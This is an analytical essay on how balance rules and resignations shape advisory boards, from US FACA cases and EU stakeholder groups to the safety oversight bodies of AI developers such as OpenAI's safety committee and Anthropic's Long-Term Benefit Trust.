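Regulated industries can also use the balance rule. The 1999 case came from a group that feared a committee on diesel fumes in mines would lead to excessively strict regulation. The court agreed to review the committee's balance but did not think the committee needed another industry member. In 2010 the tobacco company Altria objected to four voting members of a new FDA committee on tobacco, who had been expert witnesses against tobacco companies and consultants to makers of stop-smoking products. Two other tobacco companies sued the following year, relying partly on the balance rule. A right to sue is most useful to those who can afford lawyers, who are often the regulated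 companies.

### Checking the discussion instead of the seats

Walters blames much of the confusion on the courts' shared assumption that balance means a count of delegates from different interests. This makes results hard to predict and draws judges into political choices. He also thinks it creates bad incentives and an artificial division between science and politics. He would have courts read the committee's record and decide whether it covers all the relevant viewpoints. This task would be familiar to judges, who already examine in other cases whether an agency considered what it should have.

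His test has a clear advantage for affected parties, because an agency could not satisfy it by appointing one consumer member and then keeping consumers' concerns out of the discussion. However, a committee of specialists could satisfy it by hearing patients properly, even if no patient had a seat.

But a committee can record an objection accurately and then ignore it. A witness who only testifies does not draft the recommendations, question the members later or write a dissent. A judge would also still have to decide which viewpoints were relevant, which is the problem Silberman raised. The test seems more useful alongside a check on membership than in place of one.

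### A police commission with only police and prosecutors

In 2020, Judge Bates of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia heard an unusually clear case, *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Barr*. It concerned a national commission on law enforcement that President Trump had ordered in October 2019 and Attorney General William Barr had set up the following January. The commission was to study policing and recommend ways to reduce crime, increase respect for the law and help victims. The court's opinion describes the commission's membership.

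Barr appointed 18 commissioners, all current or former law enforcement professionals, such as police officers, heads of agencies and prosecutors. None had a background in criminal defence, civil rights or community organisations. Barr had written that a diversity of backgrounds was important, but when choosing commissioners he applied this only within law enforcement. Civil rights groups, defence lawyers and others could give the commission information. Fifteen working groups on particular subjects also assisted it, but their role was only to advise.

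The NAACP Legal Defense and Educational Fund (LDF), a civil rights organisation with decades of work on police reform, tried to change the commission's membership before it sued. The commission had invited public comments until 31 May 2020 and then brought the deadline forward by two months. LDF found out three days before the new deadline. On 31 March it wrote to Barr and the commission's leaders asking for more members, including civil rights leaders, public health experts and academics. The leaders reopened the comment period until 30 April but did not address the request for new members. LDF sued on the day the period closed.

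The government did not try to show that the commission was balanced. It argued that LDF had no right to sue, that judges could not review balance, and that FACA did not apply. The last argument relied on an exemption for meetings only between federal officials and elected state, local or tribal officers, or their delegates. The meetings must also be solely about running existing programmes for which the levels of government share responsibility.

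Bates rejected all three arguments. The commission was discussing new laws and local policies as well as existing programmes. More than twenty people from outside government had testified, and many had asked or answered questions. These witnesses made the commission look more open, but their participation was one reason it did not qualify for the exemption.

On 1 October 2020 he ruled that the commission broke the balance rule. It had also failed to file a charter, give proper notice of meetings or work under a designated federal official. He accepted that judges should defer to agencies over membership, but he was "hard pressed to think of a starker example" of non-compliance. The commission was meant to improve relations between the police and the public, yet nobody on it represented the affected communities. He ordered it to stop work and barred the government from publishing or relying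 on its recommendations until it complied.

By then the work was nearly finished. The commission had already sent Barr its draft report, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Judge rules federal law enforcement commission violates law, orders work stopped* (2020).

### What the ruling changed

LDF wanted the commission to start again with new members. The government wanted the only remedy to be a declaration that it had broken the law. On 2 November the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the government two options. It could bring the commission into line with FACA by balancing the membership and letting the new members participate meaningfully, or it could publish the report with the court's order attached and a statement that the commission had violated the Act.

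Bates gave several reasons for not banning the report. The commission had spent more than $4 million and needed only about another week of routine work. LDF had never asked for an emergency order during the hearings. The press had attended nearly all the hearings, and the witnesses had included civil liberties groups. A ban on publication would also raise free speech concerns, and a ban on using the advice might interfere with the President's power to take advice from anyone he chose.

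He thought a disclaimer would still matter. Barr and the President could have adopted the same policies without any commission, but a commission's support gives a policy political legitimacy. Readers would presumably give the report less weight if they learned that an unlawful and unrepresentative body had written it.

The government published the report with the disclaimer. Three days after the ruling, LDF's president, Sherrilyn Ifill, called the report "utterly discredited" and argued that a balanced commission would never have supported its conclusions (LDF 2020). She may have been right, but nobody can test this, because the government refused to resume the inquiry with different members. If two or three civil rights lawyers had joined the original 18, they might have changed some recommendations, or been outvoted and written a dissent.

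LDF won more in *NAACP Legal Defense & Educational Fund, Inc. v. Wilkinson* (2021), as the case was renamed after Barr left office. Bates found that the documents setting up the commission lacked the required safeguards against inappropriate influence. He added this finding to the disclaimer and ordered the government to begin releasing more of the commission's papers by 26 March 2021. The government could no longer withhold all the working groups' records or all the comments the public had emailed.

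The lawsuit therefore got LDF a public finding and more information, which it could use to criticise the recommendations afterwards, but no part in writing the report. LDF might have achieved more by suing earlier. Bates mentions a 1999 case in which a judge left a committee's work alone but ordered officials to try to speed up the appointment of at least one qualified environmental representative.

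### When a court blocks the members

In March 2026 a judge in Massachusetts went much further in a dispute over vaccines. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its advice has unusual legal force. The government's *Defendants Motion to Expedite Appeal* (2026) explains that insurers must cover the vaccines the committee recommends, and that a federal programme for children buys vaccines from a list the committee establishes.

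Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced all 17 members of the federal vaccine advisory committee. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and Judge Brian Murphy ruled that they could sue because the committee's work directly affected them. He found that the new membership probably broke the rule requiring balance and called some of the appointees "distinctly unqualified". According to YubaNet, he wrote that problems with the appointment process "tainted" the full committee. AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) reports that his order suspended 13 appointments and every vote taken by the new committee.

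The challengers objected mainly to the choices of the official who appointed the committee, rather than accusing vaccine makers of packing it. A law aimed only at industry influence would have missed the problem, but FACA requires balance regardless of who causes the imbalance.

Unlike the police commission's disclaimer, this ruling had practical effects. It set aside votes to weaken the recommendations on hepatitis B vaccines for newborns and on COVID-19 vaccines, and the government chose not to appeal against that part. But according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026), by 6 October the committee had not met since the ruling. It had cancelled two meetings, and a third, planned for later that month, was in doubt.

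The government argues that Kennedy cannot rebuild the committee while the court might block any new member. At the appeal hearing that day, Chief Judge David Barron complained that Murphy had not explained what authorised him to block the appointees. The challengers' lawyer replied that the block protected public health. Another question in the case is whether FACA still covers this committee after a 2025 Supreme Court decision, and the challengers say it does. Murphy's order is preliminary, so its main lesson for now is about the remedy. Blocking an unbalanced committee can prevent harm from its advice, but it leaves the regulator without a committee until somebody appoints a better one.

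### Reserved seats in the European Union

Legislators can avoid some of these disputes by fixing the number of seats for each side, so that anyone can check compliance by counting members. The law governing the European Banking Authority, as amended in 2019, gives its Banking Stakeholder Group 30 members. Thirteen represent financial institutions, and another 13 represent consumers, other users of financial services, employees and small businesses. The other four are independent academics.

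This broad quota doesn't fix the number of consumers in the second group of 13, and the group's members need not agree with one another. A bank employees' union may side with the banks on a rule that threatens jobs, while a small business may care more about getting a loan than about strong consumer protection. Silberman's objection therefore applies to quotas too, except that legislators set the categories in advance, so judges don't have to improvise them.

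The European Commission's expert groups work under looser rules from 2016. The rules distinguish people appointed in a personal capacity, who must act independently, from people and organisations that represent an interest. Officials should balance the relevant expertise and interests as far as possible under these rules. In 2015, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, had pressed the Commission to make the rules binding and to define balance for each group. Defining it for each group would make a badly balanced group easier to challenge, without imposing one formula on groups that do very different work.

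For most advisory boards, a definition for each group seems better than a quota. A quota suits a permanent board whose affected parties are well known, but a complaints body that takes on new responsibilities, as the IPCC did for customs and immigration, would soon need to revise its quota.

### Which of these rules reach AI?

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, both representatives and independent experts advise on enforcement. Article 67 creates an advisory forum, made up mostly of representatives, with members from industry, start-ups, small firms, civil society and academia. The forum must balance commercial and non-commercial interests, and its commercial members must be balanced between large and small businesses. Article 68 creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of any AI provider.

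Neither article guarantees a place to people harmed by an AI system. The Commission chooses the forum's ordinary members from stakeholders with recognised expertise in AI, so someone who lost a benefit because of a faulty automated decision would probably depend on a civil society organisation to speak for them. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has a permanent seat, which should help, but it is a public body with a much wider remit than complaints about AI.

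These bodies advise public authorities, not AI developers. The Federal Advisory Committee Act is similarly limited to committees that the US government establishes or uses. In 1989 the Supreme Court declined to apply it to an American Bar Association committee that the government consulted. A company's own safety board would probably fall outside the Act even if officials sometimes asked for its views.

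Neither FACA nor the AI Act requires a developer to include affected parties on its own safety board. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates no such legal duty either.

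## What changes when affected-side members resign or are removed?

Balance rules can secure seats for affected parties, but those members may resign, and the official who appointed them may dismiss them or leave a vacancy unfilled. The affected side loses its seat in each case, but the public learns different things. Members who resign in protest choose when to leave and usually publish their reasons. When a regulator dismisses members, it controls the timing and gives its own reasons, and whoever sits on the board next knows what happened to the last critics. An unfilled vacancy attracts the least attention because nobody has to explain it.

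### Exit and voice

A dissatisfied member's options are usually called exit and voice, terms from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving the organisation, and voice means complaining and trying to change it. Hirschman originally assumed that exit generally required no sacrifice unless people felt loyal, while voice took time, effort and perhaps money.

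A member who resigns from an advisory board gives up early sight of drafts and regular meetings with officials. But while the member stays, the regulator can cite their presence as evidence that it consulted the affected side, even if it ignored everything they said. Resigning takes that evidence away, so a threat to resign has some force, though a member can carry it out only once. City Ethics, a website on ethics in local government, points out that a tolerated dissenter who agrees to follow the rules and keep the process secret gives up this threat.

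Officials learn very little from a departure alone. Levine, in *Albert O. Hirschman on exit, voice, and loyalty*, notes that they can count the people who leave without learning why they left, and that many bureaucrats are glad to see the most troublesome people go. His main example is parents who take their children out of city schools. A board member can give reasons in a resignation letter, but officials may still be glad to see that member go. City Ethics argues that resignations have little or no effect on a badly run government unless people speak out forcefully afterwards.

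Hirschman also distinguished between exit from private goods, which he considered true exit, and exit from public goods. A shopper who changes supermarkets is finished with the old one, but a consumer group that leaves a regulator's board still represents people affected by the regulator's decisions. Such groups therefore tend to keep arguing from outside, as the police lawyers did after they left the IPCC's board.

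### Canada: half the members resign

Canada's advisory body on responsible business conduct, which advised the trade minister on the behaviour of Canadian companies abroad, was much better balanced than the police board. The Government of Canada's *Members of the multi-stakeholder Advisory Body on Responsible Business Conduct* (2018) lists fourteen members, plus the minister as chair and the Harvard professor John Ruggie as honorary chair. Seven came from civil society and trade unions and five from business associations. The other two were an Indigenous business leader and a government official.

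In January 2018 the Canadian government announced an ombudsperson to investigate alleged human rights abuses by Canadian mining, oil and gas, and clothing companies overseas. Civil society groups promoted the plan because it included powers to compel documents and witnesses. But when the government appointed Sheri Meyerhoffer in April 2019, it did not give her those powers. The minister, Jim Carr, said a legal review of the powers would take four to five weeks, but three months later he still had not published it.

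On 11 July 2019 all seven civil society and labour members and their seven alternates announced their resignations. Their joint statement appears in Amnesty International Canada's *Government of Canada turns back on communities harmed by Canadian mining overseas* (2019). They said they no longer trusted the government's commitment, and that it could restore their trust only by granting the powers under an existing law, the Inquiries Act, until Parliament passed a new one. They were objecting to a broken promise, so more seats on the board would not have resolved their complaint.

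The business associations, the government and Ruggie remained. Carr's office told the Canadian news site National Observer that it was grateful for the members' work but that walking away from dialogue was "a step backwards and regrettable". Ruggie thought "betrayed" might be too strong, because ministers' promises may have gone further than their lawyers would allow. He also thought the new office was better than the one it replaced, since the ombudsperson had a five-year term and a reasonable budget.

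The government did not change its position over the next two years. In *A strategy for the future* (2020), the foreign ministry, Global Affairs Canada, still listed the advisory body and described the ombudsperson's process as voluntary, although a company that did not cooperate in good faith could lose government trade support. The ministry also consulted about 50 people and organisations from industry, civil society and academia that March, so it could still hear from civil society without the members who had left.

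Parliament was more receptive to those members. According to the Canadian Network on Corporate Accountability's *International human rights parliamentary subcommittee studies the CORE* (2021), the network and its members were key witnesses in a House of Commons inquiry into the ombudsperson's office, and the recommendations of June 2021 reflected their main demands. Meyerhoffer confirmed at a hearing that she could not compel witnesses, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The inquiry's only unanimous recommendation was a law requiring companies to look for and prevent human rights abuses. Five years later the government had not proposed one, according to Human Rights Watch's *Canada Delivers a Blow to Corporate Accountability* (2026).

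After Meyerhoffer's term as ombudsperson ended in 2025, the government left her post empty for more than a year. At least 36 complaints were waiting for decisions, and the staff could not move them forward without an ombudsperson (Canadian Network on Corporate Accountability, *Feds leave important Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise leaderless for a year*, 2026). For those complainants, the vacancy had much the same effect as closing the office, but the government did not have to announce or defend it. In June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney revealed that the government had abolished the office, and pointed out that it had fully completed only one investigation since 2019 (Narcity, *Advocates attack Carney government's elimination of ombudsperson for forced labour*).

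The United Steelworkers, one of the unions that resigned from the board in 2019, still needed the ombudsperson's complaints system. It had since brought a complaint about wages in a Canadian retailer's supply chain in Bangladesh. In *USW condemns decision to abolish the Canadian Ombudsperson for Responsible Enterprise* (2026), the union said the case had shown how weak the office was, but it wanted the government to repair the office instead of closing it.

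### A mayor leaves the broadband committee

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, set up the Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee to advise it on expanding fast internet access more quickly. Cities were an affected party because companies wanted to put equipment on public property such as street poles. Sam Liccardo, the mayor of San José, joined knowing that telecommunications companies and their close allies held more than three-quarters of the seats.

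Liccardo resigned on 25 January 2018. In his letter, Liccardo (2018) wrote that nine months of work had not produced a single proposal that would help people without broadband. Although the affected side had seats on the committee, the working group of more than 30 people that drafted a model state law included nobody from a city government. Its draft would take away cities' control over installations. In another group, an industry representative rewrote the draft model law for cities at the last minute, displacing months of work.

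Liccardo's resignation barely changed the committee's balance. The committee carried on and other state and local representatives stayed, though Route Fifty's *San José Mayor Quits FCC Broadband Group Citing ‘Predetermined, Industry-Favoring Outcome’* (2018) describes their continuing frustration that industry interests had drowned them out. In September 2018 the FCC limited the fees cities could charge for small wireless antennas and the time they could take to process applications. This was close to the outcome Liccardo had feared, but the FCC's leaders already favoured faster installation, so he probably could not have prevented it by staying.

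A mayor with a press office, such as Liccardo, loses less by resigning than a small charity would, because he has other ways to be heard. In November 2017, Liccardo's chief innovation officer and alternate on the committee, Santosham (2017), had testified to Congress.

### Privacy groups leave the facial recognition talks

In February 2014 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, brought companies and privacy advocates together to write a voluntary code for the commercial use of facial recognition. Because this was a negotiation rather than a standing advisory board, the advocates' agreement mattered more, but the companies could also refuse anything they disliked.

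Nine groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Consumer Federation of America, withdrew from the NTIA's facial recognition process on 16 June 2015 (Hunton's *Consumer Groups Drop NTIA Multistakeholder Process*). According to the joint statement in EFF's *Privacy advocates statement on NTIA facial recognition process* (2015), they included every privacy advocate that had taken part throughout. The participants who remained were mostly from industry.

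The main dispute was over consent. Next TV's *Consumer Groups Opt Out of Facial Recognition Talks* reports that the advocates wanted companies to get people's agreement before using facial recognition on them, and that the industry side would not accept any version of this. *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw* (2015) gives the Consumer Federation's view that the process was flawed from the start because companies had no incentive to agree to limits on their business. In CIO's *Privacy groups to quit US talks on facial recognition standards*, Alvaro Bedoya, who led Georgetown University's privacy centre, said that most leading companies already asked their customers first, so the trade associations were defending a weaker standard than their own members followed.

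Bedoya also argued that the talks were no longer "multistakeholder" once all the active consumer groups had left. A trade group replied that everyone wanted the same outcome and that it still expected agreement on openness, data security and people's control over some sharing of their data (AFP's *Privacy groups quit US talks on facial recognition tech* (2015)). The talks continued, and in June 2016 the remaining participants agreed on voluntary recommendations that did not require consent. By leaving, the advocates avoided endorsing a document they opposed, but they did not improve it.

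### The consumer bureau dismisses its board

The law requires the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to meet its Consumer Advisory Board at least twice a year. In 2018 the board included consumer advocates, academics and former bank executives, so not all of its members were from the affected side. The bureau's acting director, Mick Mulvaney, had cancelled two of its meetings. On Monday 4 June, eleven members publicly criticised his leadership, and two days later he dismissed the whole board and barred its members from reapplying. The board had 25 members according to AP (2018), but 22 according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Not quite done a CFPB advisory body falls* (2018).

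Mulvaney told members he was cutting costs (Bloomberg's *Mulvaney Ousts CFPB Advisory Panels After Scrapping Meetings* (2018)). That explanation has some support, because he also dismissed the bureau's councils of community banks and credit unions, which were mostly on the side of the businesses it oversaw. By September he had appointed new, smaller bodies. According to Orrick's *CFPB announces all new advisory committee members* (2018), the consumer board went from 28 members to nine, the bank council from 19 to seven and the credit union council from 18 to seven. These are cuts of 68, 63 and 61 per cent, so the consumer board was cut only slightly more than the other two.

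The timing looks like retaliation, but Mulvaney may have planned the change before the members criticised him, since he had already cancelled that week's meeting and promised a call about the board's future. Cost does not explain the ban on reapplying, though, because an experienced member costs no more than a new one. Whatever his motive, the nine new members knew that their predecessors had lost their seats two days after criticising him, which makes frank criticism harder even on a balanced board.

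### Survivors leave a British inquiry panel

In June 2025 the British government announced an inquiry into grooming gangs, groups of men who sexually exploited girls while police and social services often failed to act. It set up a liaison panel of survivors. Four of them resigned in October after the names of the two people shortlisted to chair the inquiry leaked. One had been a police officer and the other a social worker (Chakelian, 2025, *I felt gaslit*), so both came from services whose failures the inquiry would examine.

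One of the four, Fiona Goddard, described a "toxic, fearful environment" in her resignation letter. The minister responsible, Jess Phillips, said that claims of delay or dilution were false (Hossein-Pour (2025)). The radio station LBC listed five conditions the survivors then set for returning, including Phillips's resignation, consultation with all survivors about the chair, and freedom to speak to their own support networks.

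Phillips kept her job, with the prime minister's backing. But both candidates for chair withdrew after some survivors objected to their careers (The Week's *Why is the grooming gangs inquiry falling apart?*). In December the government chose Anne Longfield, a former children's commissioner for England. The leak had already made the candidates' backgrounds a public issue, so the resignations were not the only pressure on them. Still, of the five exits, only this one preceded a change the members had sought.

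### What the exits achieved

The table compares the five cases. The entries on advice are cautious because a board's advice may change for many reasons besides a departure.

| Case | Who left | Did they win a concession? | Did the body carry on? | Did its advice shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian advisory body, 2019 | All seven civil society and labour members, out of 14 | No | The government still listed it in 2020 | No clear evidence |
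| US broadband committee, 2018 | One mayor | No | Yes | Its drafts already favoured industry |
| US facial recognition talks, 2015 | Nine privacy and consumer groups | No | Yes, with an agreed text in 2016 | The text left out consent, which industry had already rejected |
| US consumer board, 2018 | Everyone, by dismissal | Does not apply | Yes, with nine new members | No clear evidence |
| British survivors' panel, 2025 | Four survivors | Partly: both candidates for chair withdrew | The inquiry went ahead | Does not apply: the dispute was over the chair |

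The survivors probably had more influence because the inquiry existed largely to win back their trust, and it could hardly succeed if they refused to take part. The FCC could approve antennas without a mayor's support, and the companies in the facial recognition talks could publish recommendations without the privacy groups. A resignation seems most powerful when the organisation cannot do its job without the people leaving, which is rarely true of advisory board members.

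It also helps when members resign together. After Liccardo resigned, the FCC could still point to other local officials on its committee, whereas the walkout in Canada left the government's advisory body with no one from civil society. But even that walkout did not get the ombudsperson her powers, so withdrawing credibility does not guarantee a concession.

### Should a member stay or leave?

Affected-side members who stay can challenge an exaggeration before a draft becomes policy. They can also write a dissent, which is difficult from outside. When they go, the remaining members may reach agreement more easily, and officials who found them tiresome face fewer objections. Carr's office reasonably argued that dialogue between industry and civil society was worth keeping, but it was withholding the powers that had persuaded civil society to take part.

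The argument for leaving is strongest when the regulator uses the board for show. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, resigned as co-chair of Canada's net-zero advisory body in December 2025. He wrote that he had been comfortable when the government considered the group's advice and rejected it, because nobody had elected its members, but not when the process became neglected or "performative" (CKOM). Donner was an expert adviser, not a representative of an affected group, but the same distinction applies to both. A member who keeps losing arguments may still be giving the regulator outside feedback, but if the regulator never responds, the member's presence mostly lends it credibility.

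Much also depends on what a member can do after leaving. Canada's civil society groups had a parliamentary inquiry to address, and Liccardo had the backing of a city government. A small organisation whose only contact with the regulator is the board may do better to stay and put its objections on the record. If the regulator wants them back, members who resign can also keep some bargaining power by stating their conditions for returning, as the Canadian groups and the British survivors did.

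### Boards that lose members were often failing already

People resign most often from boards that are already working badly, and those boards would probably have done worse than others even if no one had left. Because of this selection problem, poor results after these exits don't show that the exits caused them.

Comparing boards that have had resignations with boards that have not can make resignations seem to cause failure even when they have no effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 out of 100 boards ignore their affected-side members and 80 listen to them. Members resign from half of the boards that ignore them and from 5 per cent of the boards that listen, so 14 boards have resignations. Suppose also that 90 per cent of the boards that ignore these members fail, compared with 10 per cent of those that listen, whether or not anyone resigns. About 67 per cent of the boards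 with resignations will then fail, compared with 19 per cent of the rest.

The effect of a resignation is hard to judge when the problems were already there. Canada's ombudsperson completed one investigation in about seven years, but she already lacked the power to compel evidence when the members resigned, and they resigned for that reason. The broadband committee had its industry majority and disputed drafts before Liccardo left. The effect of a dismissal is hard to judge for a similar reason, since a director who removes an advisory board may already have stopped listening to it, as Mulvaney's cancelled meetings suggest.

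Looking only at members who leave can also make the threat to resign seem weaker than it is. A member who wins a concession by privately threatening to resign will usually stay, and the public may never hear about the threat. Those who leave are disproportionately members whose threats failed.

A fairer test would look at boards that lost an affected-side member for unrelated reasons, such as retirement or illness, and compare changes in their advice with changes at similar boards that lost nobody. Until somebody does this, the safest conclusions are about an exit's direct effects: the affected side has fewer seats, the board loses what those members knew, and the regulator can no longer cite their presence as a sign of their support.

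## Who sits on AI developers' safety boards, and who does not?

An AI developer that sets up a safety board is appointing people to oversee itself, unlike a police complaints body, whose advisory board helps it oversee the police. The developer usually has a say in who the members are, pays for their work and supplies most of what they know about its systems.

### How this differs from a regulator's board

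Some concerns about regulators' boards are more serious for developers' safety boards, and the first is access to information. The IPCC could demand records from police forces and compare one force with another. Safety board members normally see inside only one company and rely on its staff to tell them what to ask about. Wagner worried about companies that overwhelm a regulator with technical submissions, but a developer could mislead its own board just by leaving out a test that went badly.

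Choosing the members also gives a developer more influence over its board than any police organisation had over the IPCC's. Auditors could see the imbalance on the IPCC's board by counting the seats that police organisations held. A developer's board may consist entirely of distinguished outsiders, yet the developer may have picked them because it expected to agree with them.

Regulatory capture describes developers' boards less well, because they do not regulate anybody. A board that is too lenient leaves the company with a weak internal check, but the company has not captured a public authority. The exaggeration in Crawford and Sobel's model also matters less, because a developer and advisers who share its aims have little reason to mislead each other. The greater danger is that neither will look for facts that both would find unwelcome.

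A developer can also let its safety board block a product. The IPCC had no such option, because its advisory board could not take over decisions that Parliament had given to the commissioners. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both given such bodies real powers, in different ways.

### OpenAI's committee of directors

The Safety and Security Committee that OpenAI (2024) announced in May 2024 could only make recommendations to the full board, and its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman left that September (Morris 2024, *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*). OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* describes the new arrangement as an independent board committee chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer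 website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The committee has decision power, because together with the full board it can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with its safety concerns.

Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company. The committee oversees safety across the whole organisation. No executive has sat on it since Altman left the committee, but it isn't entirely separate from the business. Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's, and the Foundation owns a large stake in the company. If delaying a release reduced the company's value, the Foundation's stake would lose value too.

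In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. He then founded a nonprofit that works on the same problem. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board, though Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining both boards.

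Christiano also works for the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. According to the Foundation's announcement, he is a senior technical adviser there and will recuse himself from all of the center's work concerning OpenAI and from all of its model evaluations. This seems designed to keep an OpenAI director out of the government's tests, but it also means the government loses his help in evaluating other companies' models. The recusal does not appear to limit his work on OpenAI's committee.

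Christiano was not an obvious choice for OpenAI's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He puts that risk at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over three years, while stressing that these are subjective beliefs. He also asks outsiders to judge developers by behaviour and results that they can verify, and by that standard his own appointment is not evidence that OpenAI is safe.

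### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh other interests against profit. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, this legal form was not enough, because it makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders. Anthropic therefore created a trust with a special class of shares. These shares let the trust elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), and the trust can now elect a majority.

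The trust is supposed to have five trustees. In late October 2026 it had four, whom UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* lists:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity,
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank,
- Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and
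- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist.

When Bernanke joined in July, Anthropic said that trustees own no shares in the company, get none of its profits and are paid only for their time and service. Existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with the company". These rules remove the most direct financial reason for trustees to favour the company, but the company still has some influence over who joins.

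Anthropic's trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can elect and remove the directors who could. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says that the trust can also block major decisions and that Anthropic has not disclosed the rules that govern the trust.

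A vacancy can undo much of this power. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic's board had seven seats in early October 2026. The trust had the right to fill four of them, but one of those was empty. That left three directors the trust had elected and three it had not, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who could break a tie. The trust's directors could not outvote the others until the trust filled the empty seat.

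Anthropic then went public in November, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). Under the new structure, its seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report, says the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under stock exchange rules. This status exempts it from the usual requirement to have an independent committee for nominating directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

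The board also has a safety and risk committee, which is the closer equivalent of OpenAI's. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both.

### Can the trust resist the company?

Critics have long doubted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has much power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, on terms that outsiders could not verify. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contains no such provision, according to loops, who concluded that any mechanism must be in the unpublished trust agreement. After reading the company's prospectus, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees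 side with them. If he is right, the trust's power depends partly on the goodwill of the people it checks.

Trustees can also go on to work for the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, became a trustee in January 2026. In August he left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Future trustees can see from his move that the company may one day offer them a job, though the move does not show that he was lenient as a trustee.

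Until shortly before his appointment, Stubbs was senior adviser on AI to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, and in that role he helped secure access to leading models, including Claude (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down*, 2026). This connection is a much weaker reason for concern than a job offer, because a customer can be a demanding critic.

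People also move between the two companies' boards. Christiano was one of the trust's five original trustees, of whom only Shah is still serving. Few people may have the knowledge, reputation and willingness to do this work, but appointing the same people repeatedly makes it more likely that members share the outlook of those they oversee.

### Advisory councils and the other developers

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is much closer to an ordinary advisory board. OpenAI announced it in October 2025 with eight members, mostly researchers in psychology, psychiatry and the effects of technology on young people. They advise on what healthy use of AI looks like, and OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions. Their work studying people whom chatbots may harm is valuable, but OpenAI chose them as experts, not as those people's representatives.

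In 2025, Anthropic set up a council on national security and the public sector to advise on how the United States and allied governments can use AI. A member who helps a defence ministry adopt Claude may learn a lot about risks, but the council's job is closer to finding good customers and uses than to deciding whether a model is safe. Counting it as a safety board would make Anthropic's oversight look broader than it is.

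Google DeepMind has described an internal Responsibility and Safety Council that its executives lead. Members of such a council can know the systems well, but they work for the people whose projects they review. Meta's best-known outside body, the Oversight Board, hears appeals about posts on the company's social networks, which is a different task from reviewing AI models before release.

Google, Meta and xAI promised a committee similar to OpenAI's when they signed the White House Accord in September 2026, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that tests them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of directors to oversee the auditors' reports. The accord does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for their work. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*,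 a hostile commentary, says the accord changes little because every leading developer already had board-level oversight of AI. The commentary does not name the committees, so its claim is hard to check.

### A standards body for the industry

The three largest developers also want a body that covers more than one company. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the planned body would have no government oversight and would start by the end of the year or early in 2027.

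Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. The reports do not explain how the authority would enforce its standards. No established news outlet had reported its launch by 4 December.

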